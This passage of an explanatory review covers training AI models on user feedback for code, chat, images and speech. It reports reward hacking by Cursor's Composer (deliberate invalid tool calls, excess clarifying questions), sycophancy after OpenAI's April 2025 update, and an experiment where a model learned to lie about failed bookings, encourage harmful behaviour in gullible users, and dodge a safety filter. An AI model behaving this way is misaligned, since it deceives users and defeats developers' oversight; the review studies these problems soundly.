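2. A program converts their reactions into rewards.
3. Training updates the model.
4. The new version takes a set of coding tests, to catch any serious decline.
5. If it passes, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

The developers tested the result on live users of Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The gains in quality are small, and the developers give no margins of error. But whether an edit stays in the code is a better measure than whether someone clicked "accept", because the programmer has had time to discover a mistake.

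The training also produced two forms of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. At first, the developers discarded any example with an invalid call because it seemed useless. Suppose that a success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call effectively earns 0. Training therefore discouraged real attempts at hard tasks but not invalid calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately when it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

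The second hack was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, and there was no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Programmers want such questions when an instruction is ambiguous, but this reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. The share of responses with edits fell sharply. The developers noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward until the share was stable.

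Both hacks were possible because the model could avoid a negative reward by doing something that earned zero. Tab's reward also allows this, but intentionally, because showing nothing is often the right choice when nobody has requested a suggestion, whereas a person who has asked Composer to fix a bug expects an attempt.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is riskier with live users but also easier to catch, because people with work to do will notice when a model isn't helping. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. But the reward may not capture that, and live users can also reward a hack, as when Meta's users gave more hearts to the version that said goodbye too often. Programmers are probably more likely to notice a hack, because code that fails to run is easier to spot than an answer that is charming but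 unhelpful.

Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour. As agents take on longer tasks, users may return only every few hours, which would make reactions rarer and the data older by the time it is used for training. But Jackson and colleagues expect each reaction to be more informative, because the user will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

### Who reacts, and to what

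Neither the users who leave reactions nor the problems they react to are a random sample. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) gave participants scenarios in which a chatbot had gone wrong. Participants with an unhelpful or irrelevant answer readily chose the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some of those with a harmful answer or a technical fault skipped the buttons and searched the menus for a way to report it, particularly if they thought the buttons were for voting. A developer who trains on thumbs-down reactions may therefore see many unhelpful answers but few of the harmful ones. Replacing the buttons isn't an obvious fix, since participants mostly preferred them to a text link or a five-star scale.

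Copying is also selective. A person who likes a factual answer may paste it into a document, while someone who enjoys a chat has no reason to copy anything. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, describe the problem with a simple equation:

observed copy = liked × acted

Each term is 1 or 0. "Acted" means that the person was in a position to copy a good answer. The log records a copy only when both terms are 1, so an uncopied answer may be bad, or it may be good but the person had no use for it elsewhere.

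Suppose that people like 80% of answers both to factual questions and in casual chat. Those who like an answer copy it 50% of the time for factual questions and 5% of the time in chat. If liking and acting are independent within each setting, 100 answers of each kind divide into four groups, which the developer can't see:

| Group | Copy in the log | Factual questions | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked, acted | Yes | 40 | 4 |
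| Liked, did not act | No | 40 | 76 |
| Disliked, would have copied a good answer | No | 10 | 1 |
| Disliked, would not have copied anything | No | 10 | 19 |

A developer who treats every uncopied answer as disliked would estimate that people like 40% of factual answers and 4% of chat answers. The reward model would learn that factual answers are ten times as likely to please. A policy trained with this reward model can't change what people ask, but it could start answering friendly messages in the style of an encyclopedia.

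If the developer knew the chance of acting, they could divide the copy rate by it. Dividing 40% by 0.5 and 4% by 0.05 gives 80% in both cases. Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, tries to learn that chance from the log. It trains one model to estimate whether a person likes an answer and another to estimate whether they act. For each uncopied answer, it calculates the probability of each of the three groups that leave no copy from these estimates. It then counts the answer as partly liked and partly disliked, retrains both models on these fractions, and repeats the process.

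Take an uncopied chat answer, and suppose the current estimates are correct, at 80% for liking and 5% for acting. The probability that the person liked it is

0.80 × 0.95 / (1 − 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.76 / 0.96 = 79%

Of 100 chat answers, the four copied ones count fully as liked and the other 96 count as 79% liked, which gives the correct total of 80. Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased when the group probabilities are right, meaning that on average it equals the loss developers would compute if they knew everyone's true opinion.

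This condition is hard to meet. Suppose instead that the models estimate 40% for liking and 10% for acting. The product is still 4%, which matches the log. An uncopied answer now has a probability of 0.40 × 0.90 / 0.96 = 37.5% of being liked, so the total out of 100 answers is 4 + 96 × 0.375 = 40, which reproduces the wrong 40% estimate. Patterns across many kinds of answer may narrow the possibilities, but the equation treats liking and acting the same way, so it can't determine which factor is which.

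Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets of explicit ratings, and simulated the copies. The naive method explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true labels. ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79%, more than any of the 14 other methods they tried. They also used the reward models to train two small language models to refuse harmful requests. On one safety test, one of these models scored 0.84 with the naive rewards and 0.93 with ImplicitRM.

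These results show that it helps to account for answers that users liked but did not visibly act on. They are less informative about differences between settings. In the simulation, the chance that a user acted depended on whether the label was positive, and the researchers then hid some of the positive labels at random. That chance did not depend on the type of question, so the tests left out the contrast between factual questions and chat that motivates the method. The tests also assumed that every copy means approval, but real users sometimes copy a paragraph to check it elsewhere or copy broken code to fix it.

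This bias affects a comparison between two versions of a chatbot less than it affects a reward model trained on the pooled log. If both versions receive the same mix of questions, the low rate of copying in chat affects them equally. The comparison can still be biased when an answer changes how likely people are to react to it or copy it for reasons other than its quality. Meta's farewells are a likely example, since a goodbye reminds people to leave a heart without making the answer any better.

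A developer needs information from outside the log to separate how often users like an answer from how often they act on it. One way to get it is to ask a random sample of users whether they liked an answer. In the example, 400 replies from each setting would give an estimate that users like 80% of answers, plus or minus 4 percentage points. Together with the copy rates, this would show that people who like an answer copy it about 50% of the time for factual questions and 5% in chat. The developer could then apply those rates to millions of unrated answers. Some people would ignore the question, and they may differ from those who reply. But the developer would know whom they had asked, whereas the log doesn't show which users ever thought of copying.

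## What rewarding user approval does to a model

Training on user approval would cause problems even if a developer could record exactly how much users liked every answer, including those that got no reaction, because people judge an answer by how it strikes them at the time. They can tell at once that an answer is friendly or agrees with them, but they may not learn for months whether its advice was sound, and they may never learn that one of its facts was wrong. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to do whatever earns approval, which can mean giving better answers but also complimenting users or leaving out bad news. Telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests is called sycophancy.

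### How a second reward changes the winner

Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a café, and the plan is poor. A candid answer scores higher on the developer's primary reward, which covers qualities such as accuracy, but a flattering answer scores higher on a second reward, which predicts whether the user will press thumbs up.

| Answer | Primary reward | Approval reward | Total |
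|---|---|---|---|
| Candid: the plan will probably lose money | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Flattering: the plan is bold and exciting | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The candid answer scores 0.5 higher than the alternative on the primary reward, but the approval reward favors the alternative by 0.8. Adding the approval reward at a weight of 1 therefore puts the candid answer 0.3 behind. The alternative scores higher overall whenever the weight on approval is above 0.625 (0.5 divided by 0.8).

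These small gaps can change behaviour greatly. Suppose the starting model flatters 30% of the time and τ, the strength of the penalty for moving away from it, is 0.25. Under the earlier rule for the best policy, training on the primary reward cuts flattery to 5%, while training on the total reward raises it to 59%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this result. Take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and let p be the probability that the starting model agrees with it. Then

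change in p = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / m

where m₁ is the average of e^(reward/τ) over the answers that agree, m₀ is the same average over those that don't, and m is the average over all answers. Agreement therefore rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Because of the exponential, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough, even if most agreeing answers score badly. The starting model matters too. If it had flattered the café owner only 1% of the time, the same rewards would have raised that to just 3%.

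Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, the model agreed more often on those questions and less often on the others.

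They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since that person holds the mistaken belief. They did not test this, but it matters for thumbs and hearts, which always come from the person who asked.

### OpenAI's update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and by the next day every user had it. Users quickly complained of its absurd praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when someone asked in jest about a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the update was a failure. That night it changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the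 previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the cause. The company trains its models on several rewards at once, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves. The April update added a reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and, as in the café example, none was meant to reward flattery. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift.

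Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on fixed sets of prompts. The results looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares them with everyone else, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to trust the users' response instead.

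Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who with colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, add that people in the A/B test were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone had objected to its excessive validation and had started a discussion channel about sycophancy. The A/B test was unlikely to settle that dispute because it measured much the same approval that the model had been trained on.

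OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results are good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even small updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It did not promise in either document to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

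The cause remains unproved. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish the reward weights or any measurement of sycophancy before and after the update, and it did not report the obvious test of training the same update without the thumbs reward. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams inside the company traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked, but no published data support this. A new reward also may not fully explain the problem. Chief executive Sam Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which includes the version that OpenAI restored. In its first statement, OpenAI described thumbs feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so it's unclear how new the signal was. The incident is much stronger evidence that approval-based tests can miss sycophancy than that the thumbs reward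 caused it.

### An experiment with simulated users

A controlled experiment had already shown that approval can have this effect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a method related to DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. After each round of training, they collected new conversations and ratings.

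In their first experiments, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. The model learned such behaviour within a few rounds in all four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked being encouraged. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
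- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful and gave better ratings later if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with the user's opinions, however extreme.

Most real people who ask for help with an addiction presumably don't want encouragement to relapse, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users gameable. A short background description suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others came across as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and still gave everyone else appropriate advice. The word "gullible" was not essential, since other differences in the descriptions had the same effect. A developer who looked only at averages would have trouble noticing the problem, because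 98% of conversations would look normal even if the model behaved badly in every conversation with a gameable user.

Two attempted remedies did not work well. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training set, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. It did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the model still became harmful, even though the filter had let through only borderline cases.

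The experiment shows that ordinary training is enough to teach a model to find and exploit users who reward such behaviour, even if they are few, provided the model can recognise them. It can't show how many real people would reward it, because the researchers wrote the prompts that made the simulated users gameable and, as they concede, the advice setting was unrealistic. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly.

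### What real users approve of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for cases where Claude might be distorting users' beliefs, making moral judgments for them, or taking over their personal decisions. In one pattern, Claude confirmed users' suspicions of an elaborate conspiracy against them. In another, it wrote romantic messages that users sent word for word.

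Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Approval was well below average when users said they had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it, but above average when they had apparently adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, only 0.076% had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%. The ratings aren't evidence that people would have preferred these answers to better ones, since each user rated only the conversation they had.

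Experiments that assign people to different chatbots avoid this weakness. In a live study in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated its answers 0.38 points higher, and their likelihood of returning 0.51 points higher, than people who talked to a less sycophantic one. Their certainty that they were in the right was also 1.06 points higher, and they were less willing to repair the conflict they had discussed. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Sabour and colleagues gave advisers based on GPT-4o a hidden objective. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful.

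People don't always prefer flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a small study, novices worked on problems with two chatbots. They rated the less sycophantic one higher for offering alternative ideas and felt they improved more with it. When a problem has a right answer, people have some evidence of whether the help was good, which they usually lack after a conversation about a quarrel.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found that the bias depends on who judges the answers and what the answers are about. It measured how much more often people preferred the more validating of two answers than the less validating one. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two models, the difference was 8.6 percentage points overall. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries,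 it was 1.5. Much of this preference was harmless, because the user's claim was valid. But for moral claims that an automated grader judged invalid, the difference was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, although the two datasets differ in many other ways.

### Sycophancy from other sources

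Models can also become sycophantic before anyone rates their answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three measures of sycophancy to test three open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the largest increases, 11.7 points on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came from reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, which involves no approval.

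These results count against the common view that human preferences are the main source of sycophancy. They are weaker evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because none of the three models trained on reactions from its own users. The models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues point out that much of the models' SFT data came from larger models that had already trained on preferences. The smaller models may have inherited some of their sycophancy from that data.

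A model's memory of the user may also cause sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with no further training. OpenAI's April update also changed memory, which is another reason not to attribute the update's sycophancy to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone.

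### The case for listening to users

Even so, developers have good reasons besides low cost to want users' reactions. Users know why they asked, whereas paid annotators mostly judge responses to prompts that someone else chose. Real use showed OpenAI how many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company admitted it had only recently recognised. OpenAI also finds that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

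Developers also need a better moral reason to overrule users' preferences than finding their taste embarrassing. Sharma and colleagues allow that high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to someone else. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users told the company they felt they had lost a friend.

Paid annotators can be fooled as well, and Williams and colleagues expect many of their findings to apply to annotators too. One important difference is that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can't adapt its flattery to that person's weaknesses.

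These arguments are stronger reasons to collect user feedback than to train on it. In April 2025, users' complaints exposed the flattery, which had scored well in summary statistics of what users liked.

### Remedies

**Later ratings.** Asking people to rate advice later gives them time to discover that it was bad. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that this would catch the messages people regret sending but miss many of the false beliefs they adopt. People may also blame themselves for bad results. One participant in *Invisible Saboteurs* thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it poor questions. Whether users come back is a poor substitute for asking them, since the rejected GPT-4o update did well on that measure. Nie and colleagues nevertheless use the number of active users and how much they chat as the main measures of success for each update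 of Meta's character chatbot. Williams and colleagues warn that later rewards could make manipulation more effective, because the model would have more time to influence the person who rates it. Their attempts to train over as many as ten turns were too unstable to show whether this happens.

**A cap on the weight.** In the café example, any weight below 0.625 keeps the candid answer ahead, but the safe limit differs from prompt to prompt. If the candid answer had led by only 0.05 on the primary reward, a weight of 0.07 would have reversed the order. A cap therefore protects least where the other rewards score two answers almost equally, as they probably do for personal advice. Meta's training on hearts made the chatbot more effusive even at a weight of 0.1.

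**A separate penalty.** Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief, and they derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. In the café example this is 0.3, which lowers flattery from 59% to the original 30% but no further, so sycophancy from earlier stages of training would remain. The method also needs a program that can detect when agreement is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples, which is good for measurement. Using it as a reward would be riskier, because training could exploit the other 8%, much as the booking model got around its filter. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, though earlier work had reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score when choosing among sampled answers.

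**Approval for evaluation only.** If a developer never trains on thumbs ratings, the model can't learn directly what earns approval. But choosing which version to release on the basis of approval still favours flattery. OpenAI built many versions of the April update and released the one that users liked best in A/B tests. Picking from a handful of versions pushes a model towards flattery far less than training on millions of ratings does, and the developer can reject a version that fails a separate test for sycophancy. That safeguard only works if the company is willing to accept less use of its product. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

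## Learning from ratings and marks on images

People can judge or correct a language model's description of an image, or they can judge an image that a model produces. For produced images, they usually give scores or mark flaws, though some experiments read their brain signals instead. One model can both describe and produce images. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation* describes training a model jointly on online images and text, so that it learned how images relate to language and to each other. Most published experiments instead use a separate image generator, in which a language model only reads the prompt. Another language model often serves as the reward model.

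### Correcting descriptions of photographs

Models that describe images often mention things that aren't there. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) found such hallucinations in 45.9% of answers from GPT-4V, the best model tested, and in 74.7% of answers from Muffin, the open model it aimed to improve. Models tended to add things that usually appear in that kind of scene, such as a person in a street.

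Two long descriptions are hard to rank when each has its own mistakes, so Yu and colleagues asked annotators to correct only the wrong segments of an answer. They collected about 1,400 corrected answers, averaging 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%.

Each original answer and its corrected version form a preference pair for DPO, modified so that tokens in a corrected segment count five times as much as the rest. If an answer has 60 unchanged tokens and four corrected ones, the corrected tokens' share of the weight rises from 6% (4 of 64) to 25% (20 of 80).

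When people checked 146 answers from the trained model, 55.5% contained a hallucination, down from 74.7%. The corrections accounted for about half of that improvement. The rest came from also training Muffin on a standard set of questions and answers about images, which by itself reduced the rate to 65.1%. But this training did not reduce invented or misdescribed objects, which appeared in 34.3% of answers with it and 33.6% without it. The corrections reduced that figure to 21.9%. On a separate automatic test of objects in detailed descriptions, the share of faulty answers fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. The extra weight on corrected tokens mattered little, since plain DPO on the same pairs gave an overall rate of 57.5%, or three more answers with hallucinations out of 146.

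A model that Yu and colleagues trained on only 200 corrections matched one trained on about ten times as many rankings from another project. The two datasets also differed in other ways, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, there is good reason to expect corrections to require fewer examples, because a corrected description differs from the original mainly where the original was wrong, while two independently written descriptions also differ in style, length and choice of detail.

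More recently, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) returned to comparisons on a larger scale in *MM-RLHF*, collecting 120,000 pairs from human annotators. According to *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025), a survey, the pairs cover images, video and safety, and the answers come from several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training weights each pair according to a reward signal, so that high-quality pairs have more influence. This training improved a 7-billion-parameter model's conversational ability by 19.5% and its safety by 60%. These measures are much broader than hallucination, so they don't show whether comparisons now reduce it as well as corrections do.

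### Clicking on the flaws in a picture

Early datasets on generated images mostly recorded which picture people preferred. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, added where the problems were. They took 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection in which, by their estimate, only about 10% of images were free of flaws such as extra fingers or floating lamps. For each image, an annotator did the following:

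1. Read the prompt and examined the image.
2. Clicked on every implausible spot and, with a different marker, every spot that didn't match the prompt.
3. Clicked on the words in the prompt that the image had missed or misrepresented.
4. Gave scores from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality.

Each click marks a disc with a radius of 1/20 of the image's height, which covers about 0.8% of a square image. Three annotators marked each image, and averaging their discs produces a heatmap. A spot that two of the three marked gets a value of 0.67. The three scores for an image were identical about 25% of the time and within one point of each other about 85% of the time.

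Liang and colleagues then trained a model to predict all these annotations from the image and the prompt. For the scores and heatmaps, training minimises the squared difference from the human values. For the words, the model repeats the prompt and tags each misrepresented word. The model's plausibility scores had a correlation of 0.69 with people's, compared with 0.01 for PickScore, a reward model trained on choices between images. A reward model can therefore learn which images people choose while learning almost nothing about plausibility, such as whether hands have the right number of fingers.

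Mismatches with the prompt were much harder to locate than implausible areas. On images where people had marked something, the predicted heatmaps had a correlation of 0.56 with the human ones for implausible areas but only 0.21 for mismatches. The model also found about a third of the misrepresented words. Mismatches are hard to locate partly because there is no obvious place to click when something requested, such as a cat, is missing.

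The team used the predictions to improve Muse, a different type of image generator from those that had made the training images. Muse produced eight images for each of 12,564 prompts. The image with the highest predicted score for each prompt went into a new training set for Muse if that score passed a threshold. Six people then compared the plausibility of images from the original and retrained versions on 100 new prompts. They preferred the retrained version 52% of the time and the original 17% of the time, and saw no difference the rest of the time.

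Liang and colleagues also used the heatmaps to repair images. A program turned each heatmap into a mask, Muse redrew only the masked area several times, and the predictor picked the most plausible result. They show examples of these repairs, but the gain that people measured came from selecting whole images by score, so it isn't evidence that the clicks helped.

### Whether location helps

In *ImageDoctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared training an image generator with and without heatmaps. They first taught a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to predict the same annotations. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.74 with people's, compared with 0.59 for the 2023 predictor. They then used it to train the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. On ImageReward, an automatic measure learned from human preferences, the generator scored 0.82 before training, 1.03 after training on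 the predicted scores alone, and 1.10 after training on both scores and heatmaps. Adding heatmaps also improved results on two other automatic measures.

A separate team examined the public code for this method and found that the heatmap only shrinks the training update where it shows a flaw (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Where, What, Why, and Importance*). This is sensible for a good picture with a deformed hand, because training reinforces the hand less than the rest, but in a bad picture training also discourages the hand less than the rest.

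Zhang and colleagues use boxes instead of clicks, because a fixed-size disc around a click doesn't show how large a flaw is. Their dataset, SDG-30K, contains 30,096 images from four recent generators. The 112 annotators drew a box around each flaw, labelled it as an artifact or a mismatch with the prompt, and noted the reason in a few words. This took about 1,085 hours, or roughly two minutes per image. Gemini 3 Pro then rated each flaw's importance from 1 to 100.

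People disagreed a great deal about where flaws were. Sixteen other annotators marked the test images again. Two boxes counted as a match if their overlap was at least half of the total area they covered, so two equal boxes would fail if one sat more than a third of a width to the side of the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and extra boxes, agreement was 0.28 for artifacts and 0.41 for mismatches. Agreement was higher, at 0.79, on whether an image contained any artifact at all. A model trained on the boxes scored 0.26 for locating artifacts and 0.39 for locating mismatches, close to the low level of agreement between people.

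To train a generator, they subtract a penalty wherever the model predicts a box:

reward at a location = R − 0.5 × σ × (artifact importance) − 0.05 × σ × (mismatch importance)

R is an existing reward model's score for the whole image, and σ is the spread of these scores across images for the same prompt. Importance runs from 0 to 1 and is zero outside the boxes. An artifact rated 80 therefore lowers the reward under its box by 0.4σ. Mismatches have a smaller coefficient because their boxes cover about ten times the area.

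With R alone, the generator FLUX.1-dev drifted towards illustration, and a detector's estimated probability that its images were real fell from 0.21 to 0.15. With the penalties, that probability rose to 0.23, and five automatic measures improved by 2.4% on average. The boxes add information about both the flaws and their location, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed. Subtracting the same total penalty from the score for the whole image would separate the two effects.

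People did judge how well the boxes guide repairs. An image editor, GPT-Image-1.5, revised 873 images, once with only the caption and once with boxes and written reasons. Two annotators preferred the version with boxes in 10.3% of comparisons and the caption-only version in 2.8%, and saw no difference in 87%. The results were similar when repairs guided by boxes and reasons were compared with repairs guided by ImageDoctor's heatmaps. Locating a flaw seems to help modestly, although here too the written reasons may account for some of the improvement.

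### Five million votes and a checklist

People can choose between images faster than they can draw boxes, so developers can collect far more choices. For *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators. The votes came from Arena, a website where people compare images from two models without knowing which model made which. The team built its reward model from Qwen3.6-27B, a language model that also takes images as input.

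Even with that many votes, the reward was easy to exploit. As the team trained the generator FLUX.2-dev on it, the predicted preference kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. The images gained generic decoration and lost things the prompt had asked for. The team added a checklist, for which a language model turned each prompt into about 18 yes-or-no questions about the requested content. The checklist reward was the share of questions that a second model answered with yes. Another checklist penalised unrequested additions for prompts that called for a literal reading. The table shows how often two automatic judges preferred the trained generator to the original.

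| Reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Votes alone | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Checklist of requested content alone | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Both | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both, with the penalty for additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |

The checklist alone did badly because the images lost detail and style. Combining it with votes still let the generator add things the prompt hadn't asked for. For example, one prompt asked for children's toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table, presumably because the checker recognises a solid toy more easily. The penalty for additions discourages this.

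Two hacks persisted under all three rewards: unrequested, garbled text and photographic realism when the prompt specified a drawing. Ban and colleagues built detectors for both. If a detector found a hack, they set any positive reward from the vote model to zero, but they gave no bonus to images without hacks. This produced a win rate of 63.5% with Gemini as judge. When they instead rewarded the generator for satisfying the detectors, the win rate was only 52.6%, perhaps because the generator learned to exploit the detectors too.

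The number of votes mattered less than the design of the reward. With all three rewards, a vote model trained on 10,000 votes gave a win rate of 53.7%, and one trained on 100,000 gave 60.7%. Increasing the number of votes to 5.6 million added only 3.5 points. These figures come from single training runs, and the team selected the best checkpoint from each run using the test prompts, which inflates the win rates somewhat.

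A live test on Arena supports the overall result. The final version averages the weights of a model trained with the veto and one trained without it. It scored 1202, compared with 1133 for the original FLUX.2-dev, a lead that corresponds to winning about 60% of votes between the two. But the voters came from the same website as the training data, so we can't tell from this test whether they were rewarding the wrong things.

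### What raters reward by mistake

One of those things is an attractive face. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank sets of four faces, then rate how attractive each face was. Participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Among the real ones, they tended to rank faces they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge image fidelity and quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). Good lighting could make a photograph look both sharper and more flattering, so the study doesn't completely separate attractiveness from quality.

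Reward models showed the same bias. The researchers edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and recorded how the scores changed. For four of the five reward models trained on human preferences, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score. The exception was ImageReward, whose instructions to raters put the least emphasis on personal taste. In another test, the researchers optimised images for one of the biased models with the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". Despite the prompt, attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 with one generator, as predicted by a separate model on a scale from 0 to 1.

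Mannering and colleagues could remove much of the bias by adjusting each score for the predicted attractiveness of the face. In one case, this cut the correlation between score and predicted attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The method works only for a bias that someone has already identified and can measure.

Other biases vary between reward models. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) found that HPSv2 gave higher scores to bright, vivid, detailed images, while PickScore gave higher scores to dim, muted, simple ones. Both learned from people's choices but have opposite biases, so neither can represent human taste in general. Combining several reward models produced more balanced images.

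Individuals do not always want balance, however. Suppose 60% of people prefer muted colours and 40% prefer vivid ones. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled choices gives muted pictures a reward 0.41 higher than vivid ones. A generator that starts out producing both equally often and trains on this reward with τ = 0.1 will produce muted pictures 98% of the time, so the 40% will almost never get what they like. To avoid this, a developer has to know who gave each rating. ImageRewardDB, the dataset behind ImageReward, has one rating per image and no labels for individual users. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) introduces PAMELA, a dataset of AI-generated art and photography in which many people rate each image and each rating is linked to the person who gave it. A reward model can therefore learn to predict one user's taste separately from the majority's.

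## Learning from ratings of speech and other audio

When a chatbot speaks, people judge its pace, intonation (the rise and fall of pitch) and emotion as well as its words. "That's so sweet" can sound delighted or bored. Speech also requires turn-taking, and a correct answer is irritating if it starts before the user has finished the question. *DuplexAct* (2026), a test for speech models, divides turn-taking into taking a turn, holding it, stopping and interrupting.

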